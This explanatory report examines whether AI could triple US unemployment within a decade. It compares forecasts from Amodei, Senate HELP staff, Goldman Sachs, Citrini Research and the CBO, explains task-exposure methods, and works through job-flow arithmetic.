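# Could AI triple unemployment in the United States within ten years? Projections, their assumptions and their record

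## What would a tripling of US unemployment mean, and who has predicted one?

Technological unemployment is joblessness caused by machines or software taking over work that people were paid to do. Economists have argued about it since the early nineteenth century, mostly over whether new jobs appear fast enough for the people who lose theirs. Artificial intelligence (AI) has reopened the argument because the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude can do office and professional work that earlier machines could not.

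Predictions of how AI will affect US unemployment vary widely. Some economists expect it to add a few tenths of a percentage point to the unemployment rate (a rise from 4% to 5% is one percentage point). Some company heads have spoken of rates of 20% or even 30%, similar to or above those of the Great Depression. A tripling over ten years falls between these predictions and would raise the rate from about 4.2% in mid-2026 to about 12.6%.

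### What the unemployment rate counts

The US government gets its unemployment figure from a monthly survey of about 60,000 households. To count as unemployed, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics in *The Employment Situation* (2026), a person must have had no job in the survey week, have been available for work, and have made some specific effort to find it in the previous four weeks. People on temporary layoff who expect their employer to call them back count even if they are not looking. Whether someone receives unemployment benefit makes no difference. The employed and the unemployed together make up the labour force, and two rates follow:

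- Unemployment rate = unemployed people ÷ labour force
- Participation rate = labour force ÷ population aged 16 and over (leaving out the armed forces and people in institutions such as prisons)

In October 2026, 7.1 million people were unemployed in a labour force of 170.7 million, a rate of 4.1%. The population was 275.7 million, so participation was 61.9%.

A person who stops looking for work is no longer counted as unemployed, which lowers both the unemployment rate and the participation rate. In a hypothetical town of 1,000 adults, 594 have jobs, 26 are looking for one, and 380 are retired, studying, caring for someone or otherwise out of the labour force. The labour force is 620, so participation is 62.0% and unemployment is 26 ÷ 620, or 4.2%. If six of the 26 give up looking, unemployment falls to 20 ÷ 614, or 3.3%, and participation falls to 61.4%, even though nobody has found a job.

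The same effect can hide much of a large loss of jobs. Suppose software replaces 52 of the town's workers. If all 52 look for new jobs and find none, 78 people out of a labour force of 620 are unemployed and the rate has tripled to 12.6%. If half of them stop looking, perhaps to retire early or return to college, 52 people out of 594 are unemployed and the rate is 8.8%, even though the town has lost the same number of jobs.

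The unemployment rate can fall even as employers cut jobs. In November 2026 it fell by a tenth of a point to 4.0%, the latest official figure, while employers cut 6,000 jobs. Rainey (2026) explained in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the labour force had shrunk by about 178,000. Participation slipped to 61.8%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026). One month proves little, since a monthly change in employment in the household survey has to reach about 650,000 before the bureau calls it statistically significant. AI is also not the obvious cause. The economist Dean Baker, whom Xinhua quoted, pointed out that with almost no net immigration the country needs few new jobs to keep unemployment from rising.

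The bureau does track people whom the headline rate misses. In October, 6.0 million people outside the labour force wanted a job, including 448,000 "discouraged workers", who had stopped looking because they believed no jobs were available to them. Adding all 6.0 million to both the unemployed and the labour force would give a rate of about 7.4%. Another 4.8 million people counted as employed were working part time because their employer had cut their hours or they could not find a full-time job. AI could therefore do considerable harm to American workers without tripling the official rate. The rate would triple only if enough people lost their jobs, kept looking for work and did not find it.

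### How high 12.6% would be

If 12.6% of November's labour force of roughly 170.5 million were unemployed, that would be 21.5 million people, about 14.7 million more than now. (Tripling November's 4.0% rate would give 12.0%, a difference too small to matter here.) The table compares a tripling with the worst episodes of the past century.

| Date | Unemployment rate | Same rate in today's labour force |
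|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | 4.0% | 6.8 million |
| October 2009, after the financial crisis | 10.0% | 17.1 million |
| Late 1982, after the Federal Reserve's fight against inflation | 10.8% | 18.4 million |
| **A tripling from mid-2026** | **12.6%** | **21.5 million** |
| April 2020, during the Covid-19 shutdowns | 14.8% | 25.2 million |
| 1933, the low point of the Depression | about 25% | about 43 million |

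The 1933 figure is an annual average that economists reconstructed later. Since the modern monthly series began in 1948, the rate has exceeded 12.6% only in April and May 2020. Most people unemployed that April were on temporary layoff, and the rate fell below 7% by the end of the year. An AI-driven rise would presumably be harder to reverse, because employers would have no reason to call anyone back. The 1930s are the only American precedent for a lasting rate of 12.6%.

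Journalists often get these conversions slightly wrong. McIntyre (2025), in *AI Could Take US Unemployment to a Grim 10%*, estimated that AI would need to put 8 million more people out of work to bring the rate to 10%, but the number is about 10 million based on the bureau's figures.

### Where the claim comes from

No authority seems to have explicitly predicted that AI will triple US unemployment in ten years. The closest is a misreported prediction. Keppler opened an article for the Academy of Management, an association of management scholars, by reporting that the head of a leading AI company had predicted 20% unemployment "within ten years". The executive, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which makes Claude, had said one to five years.

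People who look ten years ahead tend not to give a national unemployment rate. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose work underlies modern AI, expects mass unemployment, but says of what the world will look like in ten years, "We have no idea what's going to happen", as Fore (2026) reported in *‘Godfather of AI’ says billionaires like Elon Musk are right*. In May 2026 the University of Chicago's business school asked a panel of US economists whether AI would bring a "substantial increase" in unemployment in advanced countries over ten years. It did not define substantial, and the experts were "rather unsure", according to Chicago Booth's *Even Economists Aren’t Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market*. The forecasting site Metaculus gives a ten-year figure, but only for new graduates. Its *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* forecasts that their unemployment rate will nearly double between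 2025 and 2035.

The prominent predictions with a ten-year horizon estimate job losses but give no unemployment rate, while those that give a rate have horizons of five years or less. "Triple in ten years" seems to combine the two. Tripling is still a useful threshold because it gives a specific rate, 12.6%, against which anyone's prediction can be tested.

### Amodei's 10 to 20%

In a May 2025 interview with the news site Axios, Amodei said AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20% within one to five years, so by May 2030 at the latest. VnExpress noted that the rate at the time was 4.2%. The bottom of his range is about 2.4 times that rate and the top is nearly five times, so only the upper part of the range amounts to a tripling. Retellings tend to omit the lower figure. Keppler gave only the 20% figure, as did Becker's Hospital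 Review in *AI job disruption could lead to 20% unemployment in 5 years*.

Amodei himself has used the measure loosely. In the same interview, he imagined a future with a cure for cancer, 10% economic growth and a balanced budget in which "20% of people do not have jobs". He evidently meant the unemployment rate, since about 41% of Americans aged 16 and over already do not have jobs, including pensioners, students and parents at home.

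Amodei also said "could", and attached no probability. His remark is partly a forecast of what he expects to happen and partly a warning, which may only describe what he thinks is likely enough to worry about. He has come closer to a plain forecast elsewhere. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reports that he would "bet pretty strongly against" new jobs fully making up for the lost ones.

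He explained to CNN that AI was starting to beat people "at almost all intellectual tasks". His essay "The Adolescence of Technology", which Tawil summarises, argues that earlier machines improved over decades, affected particular industries and left people obvious things to do, such as loading raw materials and operating the machine. AI has improved greatly in a few years, it threatens junior staff in many fields at once, and its weaknesses are disappearing quickly. On this view, a paralegal who loses her job cannot simply retrain as a bookkeeper, because AI threatens bookkeeping jobs too.

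The argument holds only if AI becomes able to do most of the tasks in most white-collar professions, employers use it to replace people, and too few new jobs appear. Tawil gives the best evidence for the first condition. OpenAI's GDPval test consists of 1,320 professional tasks that take an expert seven hours on average. On a subset of 220 tasks, expert judges rated the work of GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, as equal to or better than a professional's 83% of the time.

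A test of that kind cannot show what employers and markets will do, and the doubters have a stronger case on that question. A model that is right 99% of the time may still need someone to check all of its output. Companies take years to reorganise around a new technology. Cheaper services can also bring in new customers and so create new work. Those who expect mass unemployment reply that demand for some things hardly grows when the price falls. Tawil gives the example of a supermarket that replaces four cashiers with four kiosks and one attendant. The shop's productivity rises and three jobs are lost, since nobody buys more groceries because of the kiosks.

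Amodei's two figures are also hard to reconcile. In today's labour force, a 20% unemployment rate means about 34 million unemployed people, 27 million more than now. For those 27 million to be half of all entry-level white-collar workers, there would have to be about 55 million such workers, a third of everyone with a job, which seems too many. The top of his range therefore requires other job losses, such as heavy cuts among senior staff or losses from a slump in spending as people who have lost their jobs cut back. The bottom of the range is easier to reach because it requires only about 10 million more unemployed people, or half of about 20 million entry-level workers, although even this assumes that none of the 10 million finds other work.

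Anthropic has since set out three scenarios of its own, which *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) discusses. As of July 2026, the company's head of economics, Peter McCrory, saw no significant effect of AI on the US labour market, according to *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

### The Senate staff's 97 million jobs

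In October 2025 a group of Senate staff published a much larger number. They worked for Senator Bernie Sanders, the senior minority member of the Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP). The subtitle of the Senate HELP Committee's *The Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers* (2025) announces that AI and automation could destroy nearly 100 million US jobs in a decade. The exact total was 97 million, and the staff got it by asking ChatGPT, or more precisely GPT-4.1, one of OpenAI's models at the time. They proceeded as follows:

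1. They took a federal database of occupations, O*NET, which lists the tasks that each job involves. Detailed tasks were available for 774 of its 867 occupations, 15,638 tasks in all.
2. They asked GPT-4.1 to place each task in one of four classes, according to what technology could do within ten years: no automation, automation with a human in the loop, partial automation or full automation. The question covered robots and other machines as well as software.
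3. They combined the ratings into one automation score per occupation, giving an occupation's core tasks twice the weight of its supplementary ones.
4. They converted the score into a percentage of workers displaced.
5. They multiplied that percentage by the number of people in the occupation in 2023, and added up the results.

Fast food and counter workers had the largest projected job loss, at 89%, or 3.3 million jobs. The projected loss was 83% for customer service representatives, 64% for accountants, 54% for software developers, 47% for truck drivers and 40% for registered nurses.

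Most of the problems are in the fourth step, which the staff's account of the method covers in half a sentence. The model rated tasks, so at best it measured exposure, which is the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it for them. Exposure differs from displacement, which is the loss of a job because AI does the work. If machines could do 40% of what a nurse does, a hospital might employ 40% fewer nurses. It might instead keep them all and let them spend longer with patients, or hire more because each treatment had become cheaper. The staff's calculation allows only for the first outcome, and it leaves out what the machines would cost, how quickly employers would install them, and any new jobs.

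The ratings are also weak evidence, because GPT-4.1 had no special knowledge of what robots will be able to do in 2035. A language model answers such a question with something plausible based on what people have already written about automation, so its ratings are more like a poll of received opinion than a measurement. The staff's tables put fast food losses at 3,310,372 jobs, but that precision comes entirely from the employment statistics. Much of the total also depends on robotics. The model estimated that 81% of hand labourers and freight movers would lose their jobs, along with 61% of janitors, and progress in chatbots is little guide to whether machines could do either kind of work.

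The exercise may still give a rough ranking of occupations. Customer service (83%) is plausibly more open to automation than personal care (25%). But the exercise has very little value as a count of future job losses, and the staff partly concede this. They wrote that "no one knows exactly what will happen" and described the result as "one potential future" in which corporations push ahead aggressively. The result is therefore a scenario, a calculation of what follows if certain assumptions hold, with no claim about how likely they are.

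### Lost jobs and unemployment rates

Neither the summary nor the results section of the staff's report gives an unemployment rate. GlobeSt (2025), a property news site, put the rate in this scenario at "over 61%" and credited the figure to the Senate staff. The figure seems to come from dividing 100 million lost jobs by a workforce of 163.4 million. It would be right only if everyone who lost a job during the ten years were still unemployed and looking for work at the end. The same article gives a rate of just over 6% if a tenth as many jobs were lost, which is too low because it leaves out the 7 million people who are already unemployed. Adding 10 million to them would make the rate 10%.

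The bigger problem is that lost jobs add up over the decade, while the unemployment rate describes a single week. In October 2026, 2.2 million of the unemployed had been out of work for less than five weeks. At that pace, well over 200 million spells of unemployment begin every ten years, yet the rate can stay near 4% because about as many end. The staff's 97 million lost jobs, spread evenly over the decade, would add some 800,000 people a month to the newly unemployed. That would be an enormous shock, but its effect on the rate would depend on how quickly those people found other work.

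### Citrini's 10.2% and the company heads

The most talked-about unemployment rate of 2026 came from a fictional memo to investors, "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis". The investment research firm Citrini Research published it with Alap Shah in February and dated it June 2028. In the story, AI succeeds as well as the optimists hope, but this harms the economy. By June 2028, unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500, an index of large US companies' shares, has fallen by 38%.

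The opening, which OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* reproduces, describes the text as "a scenario, not a prediction", meant to explore an unlikely but damaging outcome. Investors took it seriously enough for the trading firm Citadel Securities to publish a rebuttal. According to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, the firm complained that the authors had ignored the fundamentals of macroeconomics. The scenario's 10.2% unemployment is about 2.4 times the mid-2026 rate, which is less than a tripling, and close to the peak of 2009. The scenario is extreme because unemployment reaches that level in a little over two years.

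Dan Schulman, the chief executive of Verizon, went much further, predicting 20 to 30% unemployment within two to five years, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in *AI Could Destroy 25 Million US Jobs* (McIntyre, 2026). A rate of 30% would exceed the worst of the Depression. McIntyre connected the prediction with a Boston Consulting Group estimate that AI could eliminate up to 25 million US jobs, to which he added a current unemployment rate of 5%. The actual rate was a little over 4%, and adding 25 million people to today's unemployed would bring it to about 19%, again only if none of them found work. Jim Farley, the head of Ford, said in June 2025 that AI could eliminate "literally half of all white-collar jobs" in the US. The Senate HELP Committee staff, who quote him, give his horizon as the next decade. Like some others, he predicted job losses without giving an unemployment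 rate.

It is hard to know how much weight to give such statements. Chief executives know their own hiring plans better than any economist. But executives who cut 10,000 staff do not see where those workers go next, and the unemployment rate depends on that. Amodei also has a commercial interest, because he sells the technology, and it would be valuable if it could replace half of all junior office workers.

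Some of the most startling predictions cover particular groups rather than the whole country. *New college grad unemployment will spike to 35% in 2 years* (Munis, 2026) reports Senator Mark Warner's March 2026 warning of 35% unemployment among new college graduates within two years. Rates for particular groups are often far from the national rate. Unemployment among American teenagers was 13.9% in October 2026, which is higher than a tripled national rate but was not widely seen as a crisis.

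### The half-point estimate

Other economists predict a much smaller rise. Goldman Sachs estimated in 2025 that unemployment would rise temporarily by about half a percentage point while AI spreads through the economy, or about 850,000 people in today's labour force. Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site Indeed, gives a range of 0.5 to 3.5 points by 2040. Even 3.5 points would raise the rate only from 4.0% to 7.5%, over fourteen years. In its projections, unemployment rises because AI reduces demand for well-paid office workers, who cannot easily move into the occupations where AI is little help and employers run short of people.

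A forecast of low unemployment can still include many lost jobs. Goldman Sachs's latest estimate is that AI could displace one in 11 workers, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*. That is about 15 million people, and the unemployment rate would almost exactly triple if they were all out of work and looking for jobs at the same time.

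## How do economists estimate how much work AI will take over?

Most estimates of AI's effect on jobs, including the Senate staff's 97 million, start with the tasks that make up a job. An accountant may prepare tax returns, meet clients and train junior staff, and AI could be good at preparing returns but little help with training. Some earlier studies rated whole occupations, as Carl Frey and Michael Osborne did when they estimated that 47% of US jobs were at high risk. Rating tasks allows for AI taking over only part of a job.

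Economists usually start with O*NET, the federal database of tasks that the Senate staff also used. They score each task for whether AI could do it or speed it up, then average the scores within each occupation. To get a national figure, they average across occupations, weighting each one by how many people work in it or what they earn.

### Scoring one occupation

Many later estimates reuse the scores that Eloundou, Manning and colleagues published in *GPTs are GPTs* (2023). Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. They covered 19,265 tasks in 1,016 occupations, and asked whether a language model could at least halve the time a person needs for a task without lowering the quality. Each task went into one of three classes:

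- E1: a chatbot alone could halve the time.
- E2: a chatbot alone could not, but software built on top of one could.
- E0: neither could.

The table applies the method to a simplified version of a medical assistant's job. The first rating is real, but the other ratings and the weights are invented for illustration. Core tasks count double, as in the Senate staff's calculation.

| Task | Weight | Class | Low measure | Middle measure | High measure |
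|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorise drug refills and inform pharmacies | 2 | E1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Take patients' medical histories | 2 | E2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Draw blood | 2 | E0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Schedule appointments | 1 | E2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Clean examination rooms | 1 | E0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Weighted average** | | | **25%** | **44%** | **63%** |

The low measure counts only the tasks a chatbot could do alone. The high measure also counts every task that extra software would make possible. The middle measure counts each of those as half a task, because someone would have to pay for the software.

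The national estimate depends heavily on the choice of measure. In a single study, the share of US workers with at least half of their tasks exposed is about 3% on the low measure, 19% on the middle one and 49% on the high one.

The ratings are also rough. Human raters and GPT-4 scored the tasks separately and agreed on the middle measure only 66% of the time. The human raters knew language models well but mostly had no experience of the occupations, and barbers were rated as fairly exposed. The scores are also out of date, because the raters had in mind chatbots that could not see images. A new rating would presumably move many tasks into E1.

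Even a perfectly accurate exposure score would measure how much of a job's work AI could affect, not how many workers it would displace. Eloundou and colleagues deliberately did not distinguish between AI that helps workers and AI that replaces them.

### Counting actual use

In 2026 Anthropic combined the 2023 scores with records of how people use Claude into a measure it calls observed exposure. A task counts only if a language model could theoretically speed it up and it appears often enough in work-related use of Claude. It counts fully if Claude does it without much human involvement, and half if Claude helps a person do it. An occupation's score is the average across its tasks, weighted by the time each one takes.

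Anthropic had not observed Claude authorising drug refills, so that task would add nothing to the medical assistant's observed exposure. Suppose Claude helps people take medical histories, but it schedules appointments by itself. If the weights in the table match the time spent on each task, observed exposure is (2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1) ÷ 8, or 25%, compared with 44% on the middle theoretical measure.

Observed exposure is often far lower than theoretical exposure. In computing and mathematical occupations, theoretical exposure is 94% and observed exposure is 33%. Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 75%, and data entry keyers are at 67%. About 30% of workers, including cooks, bartenders and motorcycle mechanics, have zero observed exposure.

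A task counts once people use Claude for it enough, even if most programmers still do it by hand, so a score of 75% does not mean that Claude does three-quarters of the country's programming. But the measure is too low in that it leaves out ChatGPT, Gemini and every other rival product.

For every 10 percentage points of additional observed exposure, the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 0.6 points less job growth between 2024 and 2034. The theoretical scores alone don't correlate with the projections. This only mildly supports the new measure, since the bureau's past projections for occupations have been little more accurate than extending existing trends.

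Anthropic also calculated that if every worker in the most exposed tenth lost their job, US unemployment would rise from 4% to 13%, slightly more than triple. The company meant this to illustrate what its method could detect, and assumed that nobody would find another job or stop looking for one.

### What the 11.7% is a share of

*The Iceberg Index* (2025), by Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Oak Ridge National Laboratory and several other institutions, estimates that AI could already do work that accounts for 11.7% of US wages. In late 2025, news outlets ran headlines that wrongly gave this figure as the share of the US workforce that AI could replace.

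The researchers modelled 151 million American workers, who earn more than $9.4 trillion a year in total. They catalogued over 13,000 AI tools and used a language model to infer which skills each tool could perform, with people reviewing the results. They estimated that 11.7% of total wages, or about $1.2 trillion, pays for those skills. (These figures don't quite match, since 11.7% of $9.4 trillion is $1.1 trillion.) The estimate covers office and professional work that software can do, and excludes robots.

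The share of wages exposed to AI can be very different from the share of jobs. Suppose an office has one lawyer, who earns $120,000, and three cleaners, who earn $40,000 each. If AI could do all of the lawyer's work and none of the cleaners', 50% of wages would be exposed but only 25% of jobs. If AI could instead do 11.7% of the work in every job, the index would be 11.7% even though AI could not do any whole job.

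Mistaking the 11.7% for a share of jobs gives 17.7 million of 151 million workers, enough to more than triple the unemployment rate if they all lost their jobs, looked for work and found none. Chopra and colleagues reject that reading, writing that the index "does not predict job losses, adoption timelines, or net employment effects".

The 11.7% figure is also less well tested than it may appear. When the researchers compared their method with Claude use in each state, the two agreed 69% of the time on whether a state was a leader, a laggard or in between. But that test used a narrower index for technology occupations, which account for only 2.2% of wages, so it provides little evidence about whether the method works for the administrative and financial jobs included in the 11.7%.

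### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

Going from exposure to employment requires a theory of how companies and customers respond. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo provided the most widely used one in a series of papers from 2018 onwards. They distinguish three effects of automation:

- Displacement: machines take over tasks, so companies need fewer workers to produce the same amount.
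- Productivity: costs fall, so customers buy more of the product or spend their savings on something else, which raises demand for workers in tasks that machines cannot do.
- New tasks: the technology creates work that did not exist before and that people do better than machines.

Suppose an insurer employs 100 claims handlers and AI takes over half of their work. This displacement reduces the number it needs to 50. The insurer then lowers its premiums and sells 20% more policies, which raises the number to 60. It also hires 10 people to check the AI's decisions and handle appeals, so it ends up with 70 staff. The insurer has 30 fewer jobs, though some may reappear wherever customers spend the money they save on premiums. If sales had doubled instead, it would have ended up with 110 staff.

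Exposure scores relate only to displacement. People who expect mass unemployment think that the productivity effect will be weak in many services, and that AI will learn new tasks almost as soon as they appear. Doubters reply that the productivity effect and the creation of new tasks have made up for displacement in the long run. Acemoglu and Restrepo do not think this happens automatically. In a 2019 paper they found that displacement in the US had been stronger since the late 1980s than in the previous forty years, and the creation of new tasks weaker. They worry most about "so-so" technologies, which are good enough to replace workers but barely reduce costs. Tawil's supermarket kiosks are an example.

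### Acemoglu's formula

Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, later used the same framework to estimate how much AI will add to the economy. His calculation, in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025), relies on a version of Hulten's theorem:

Productivity gain = share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

Productivity here means total factor productivity, or how much the economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. For a ten-year period, Acemoglu's numbers work out as follows:

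1. About 20% of tasks, weighted by wages, are exposed to AI.
2. Companies will find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those, so AI affects 20% × 23% = 4.6% of tasks.
3. AI reduces the labour cost of an affected task by 27%. Labour is a little over half of the total cost, so the total cost falls by about 14.4%.
4. The productivity gain is 4.6% × 14.4% = 0.66%.

That is the gain for the whole decade, or less than 0.1% a year. Acemoglu thought even this was probably too high, because the experiments behind the 27% involved tasks that are easy for AI to learn. When he allowed for harder tasks, his estimate fell to less than 0.53%.

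Other economists have put different numbers into the same formula. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, expects a gain more than twice as large (Arnon, 2025, *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*).

| Input or result | Acemoglu | Penn Wharton |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work exposed | 20% | 40% |
| Share of exposed work worth automating | 23% | 23%, rising later |
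| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 25%, rising to 40% |
| Productivity gain | 0.66% over ten years | 1.5% by 2035, 3.7% by 2075 |

Most of the difference comes from exposure, because the two estimates interpret the same ratings differently. The ratings are a second set from Eloundou and colleagues, which sorts tasks into five classes by how much of each task AI could complete. One class, scored 0.5, covers tasks that AI could do 50 to 90% of. According to Arnon, Acemoglu took the score to mean that AI could do exactly 50% of each task, which put the whole class just below his cut-off. Penn Wharton includes the class and assumes that AI could do 70% of each task. It also gives more weight to tasks that AI could almost complete.

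Anthropic's estimate is much higher. *AI Economics* (2026) compares it with Acemoglu's and attributes the entire gap to the time AI saves on each task. Acemoglu took his figure of 27% from controlled experiments. Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory of Anthropic used Claude to estimate the time saved in people's conversations with it. Their figure was about 80%, which doesn't count the time people later spend checking the results. Replacing 27% with 80% would triple Acemoglu's productivity gain to about 2% over the decade. But Tamkin and McCrory's headline estimate is that labour productivity will rise by an extra 1.8% every year, so the time saved cannot be the only difference. They must also expect companies to use AI for far more than 23% of exposed tasks.

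That 23% is probably the least reliable number in the formula. It comes from a study of computer vision (software that interprets images), but Acemoglu and Penn Wharton both apply it to language models. The cost savings are out of date, since several of the underlying experiments used ChatGPT and coding assistants from 2022 and 2023. Newer models can do much more, which suggests that Acemoglu's estimate is too low.

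The formula doesn't include an unemployment rate, but its inputs show roughly how much labour AI would free up. Acemoglu's numbers give 4.6% × 27%, or 1.2% of all work measured by wages. Penn Wharton's give a little over 2% at first and 6% after two decades or more, when AI affects 15% of the economy and saves 40% of the labour cost. For unemployment to triple, 8.4% of the labour force would have to become unemployed. Even if all the freed labour turned into unemployment, the rate would not triple within ten years under either set of numbers.

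The case for a tripling depends heavily on whether AI replaces workers or makes them faster. Penn Wharton's initial inputs imply that AI affects about 9% of the economy's work. If AI did all of that work itself, and the displaced workers found no other jobs, unemployment would roughly triple. The early experiments mostly measured how much AI speeds workers up.

### Why official projections show no AI unemployment

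The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) produces the economic projections that Congress uses for its budgets. In January, CBO (2026) projected that unemployment would be 4.6% at the end of 2026 and 4.4% at the end of 2028. It listed AI among the causes of economic growth but did not mention AI when discussing the labour market. In February, CBO (2026) extended its projections to 2036 and projected that unemployment would fall to 4.2% in 2032.

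In these projections AI is mainly good news. Fortune (2026) reported that CBO calls it an "offsetting factor" as growth in the labour force slows. The projected effect is small, adding 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the coming decade. Douglas Elmendorf, a former director of CBO, told Columbia Gorge News that he would assume a bigger boost, though he doubted anybody could know the right number.

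The return to 4.2% in the later years is largely an assumption built into CBO's method. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) describes unemployment as reverting to its "noncyclical rate". FRED's *Noncyclical Rate of Unemployment (NROU)* defines this as unemployment from all causes except swings in total demand, so it includes people who are between jobs or whose skills do not match the vacancies. CBO models economic ups and downs for about five years and then relies on estimates of the economy's capacity, according to the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *February 2026 CBO Baseline Webinar* (2026).

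CBO could still allow for AI by raising its estimate of the normal unemployment rate, which would include unemployment caused by a mismatch between displaced workers and the available jobs. But its estimate of that rate for the end of 2035 remains 4.2%.

The assumption is a sensible default because US unemployment has come back down after every recession since 1948, even though output per worker has risen several times over. CBO also aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes, and a tripling could be a serious risk and still be far from the middle. But CBO did not test whether AI will change unemployment, so its 4.2% projection is not evidence that it won't. CBO described its January projections as "highly uncertain".

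Penn Wharton makes a similar assumption implicitly. Arnon projects that AI will raise both productivity and GDP by 1.5% by 2035, which is possible only if the economy uses about as much labour and capital as it would have without AI. A lasting loss of millions of jobs would be the main cause of AI unemployment and would reduce GDP, but the projection does not allow for one. It also leaves out new tasks, which are one of the main remedies for that unemployment.

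Other researchers state the assumption explicitly. Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026) describes a scenario from a team at Yale in which productivity grows by 2.5% a year for five years, up from 1.8% over the past decade. In its most favourable version, full employment continues because workers move fairly gradually into new jobs.

In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) add four AI scenarios to the Congressional Budget Office's projections for the next thirty years, without giving any scenario a probability. Two of the four have no job losses. In the third, unemployment ends up 1 percentage point higher than it otherwise would be, and labor force participation 1 point lower. In the fourth, AI permanently displaces many workers, unemployment rises by 2 points and participation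 falls by 4. The economists assumed these figures in order to study the effects on the federal budget.

The fourth scenario would raise the official unemployment rate only to about 6.2%, but that rate would leave out many of the people who lost their jobs. In today's population, a 4-point fall in participation would take 11 million people out of the labour force. If they were all still looking for work, the unemployment rate would be about 12.3%, almost exactly a tripling.

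## How do lost jobs turn into a higher unemployment rate?

The unemployment rate depends on how many people become unemployed each month and how long they stay unemployed. A count of displaced workers includes only some of the people who become unemployed, and it doesn't measure how long they go without work. Goldman Sachs can therefore expect AI to displace 15 million Americans over a decade and still expect unemployment to rise by less than a percentage point.

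### The flow formula

Economists link the two with a simple model. The separation rate, s, is the share of employed people who become unemployed in a month. The job-finding rate, f, is the share of unemployed people who find work in a month. With E people employed and U unemployed, s × E people become unemployed each month and f × U people find jobs. Unemployment is steady when these flows are equal:

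s × E = f × U

Dividing both sides by the labour force gives s × (1 − u) = f × u, where u is the unemployment rate. Solving for u gives:

u = s ÷ (s + f)

In the hypothetical town of 1,000 adults, 594 people have jobs and 26 are looking for one. If f is 30%, about eight of the 26 find work each month. Unemployment stays at 4.2% as long as about eight of the 594 lose their jobs in the same month, which is a separation rate of 1.3%. The table shows three ways to triple the unemployment rate. All figures are rounded.

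| | Separation rate | Job-finding rate | Unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.3% | 30% | 4.2% |
| Many more people lose their jobs | 4.3% | 30% | 12.6% |
| Jobs become much harder to find | 1.3% | 9% | 12.6% |
| Some of both | 2.6% | 18% | 12.6% |

Job losses alone would have to be very large to triple the unemployment rate. If 30% of 21.5 million unemployed people found work every month, about 6.5 million others would have to lose their jobs every month to keep the rate at 12.6%. That is 4.3 million more than at the starting point, an increase over five times as large as the 800,000 a month implied by the Senate staff's estimate of 97 million lost jobs. If the job-finding rate somehow stayed at 30%, those 97 million losses would raise the unemployment rate by only about 1.6 points.

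A fall in the job-finding rate is a more plausible route. If 30% of unemployed people find work each month, the average search lasts 1 ÷ 0.3 months, or a little over three months. If the rate falls to 9%, the average search lasts 11 months and unemployment triples, even if layoffs don't increase. The mixed case is close to a severe recession. In 2009 and 2010, only about one in six unemployed Americans found work each month. AI would have to make the job market somewhat worse than it was then, and keep it there.

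### Checking the formula against current flows

The 30% job-finding rate is a round number close to the actual rate. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor force status flows by sex, October 2026* (2026), 1.56 million of 163.2 million employed people (1.0%) became unemployed that month, and 1.87 million of 7.1 million unemployed people (26%) found work. Rates were similar in the previous four months, with separation rates of 0.8 to 1.0% and job-finding rates of 24 to 26% (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026).

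With October's rates, the formula gives an unemployment rate of 3.5%, but the actual rate was 4.1%. The result is too low because the formula leaves out people who enter or leave the labour force. In October, 1.8 million people from outside the labour force, such as new graduates and parents returning after a break, started looking for work, while 1.6 million unemployed people stopped looking. Including both groups raises the monthly inflow to 2.1% of the employed and the outflow to 48% of the unemployed, and the formula then gives 4.1%.

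About 4.9 million employed people left the labour force directly in October, three times as many as became unemployed, so many workers displaced by AI may never be counted as unemployed. But if companies stop hiring graduates because AI does junior work, unemployment rises even though nobody has lost a job.

The formula also assumes that every unemployed person has the same chance of finding work. If everyone had a 30% chance each month, about 11% of the unemployed would have been out of work for 27 weeks or more. The actual share in October was 27.6%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Many people find work quickly while others stay unemployed for months, so AI's effect on the unemployment rate depends on which group displaced workers join.

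### How Goldman Sachs gets from 15% to 9% to about half a point

Goldman Sachs expects AI to raise US labour productivity by about 15% once companies fully adopt it. In August 2025, Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the Global Workforce?* (2025) estimated that AI would then displace 6 to 7% of workers, or 3 to 14% under different assumptions. The bank's estimate of a half-point rise in unemployment comes from the same research. A January 2026 note from the bank, quoted by Edwards (2026) in *‘Humans could go the way of horses’*, put the peak rise at about 0.6 points, or 1 million people.

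By June the estimate of displacement had grown to 9%. In the Goldman Sachs podcast *How will AI impact the labor market*, the bank's economist Joseph Briggs said this meant 15 million people over ten years. He still expected unemployment to rise by less than one point "in any given year". He evidently meant that the total effect would stay below a point throughout the ten years, because he expects new jobs to absorb the displaced workers. Taken literally, though, his words would allow a rise of nearly a point every year for ten years, which would more than triple the rate.

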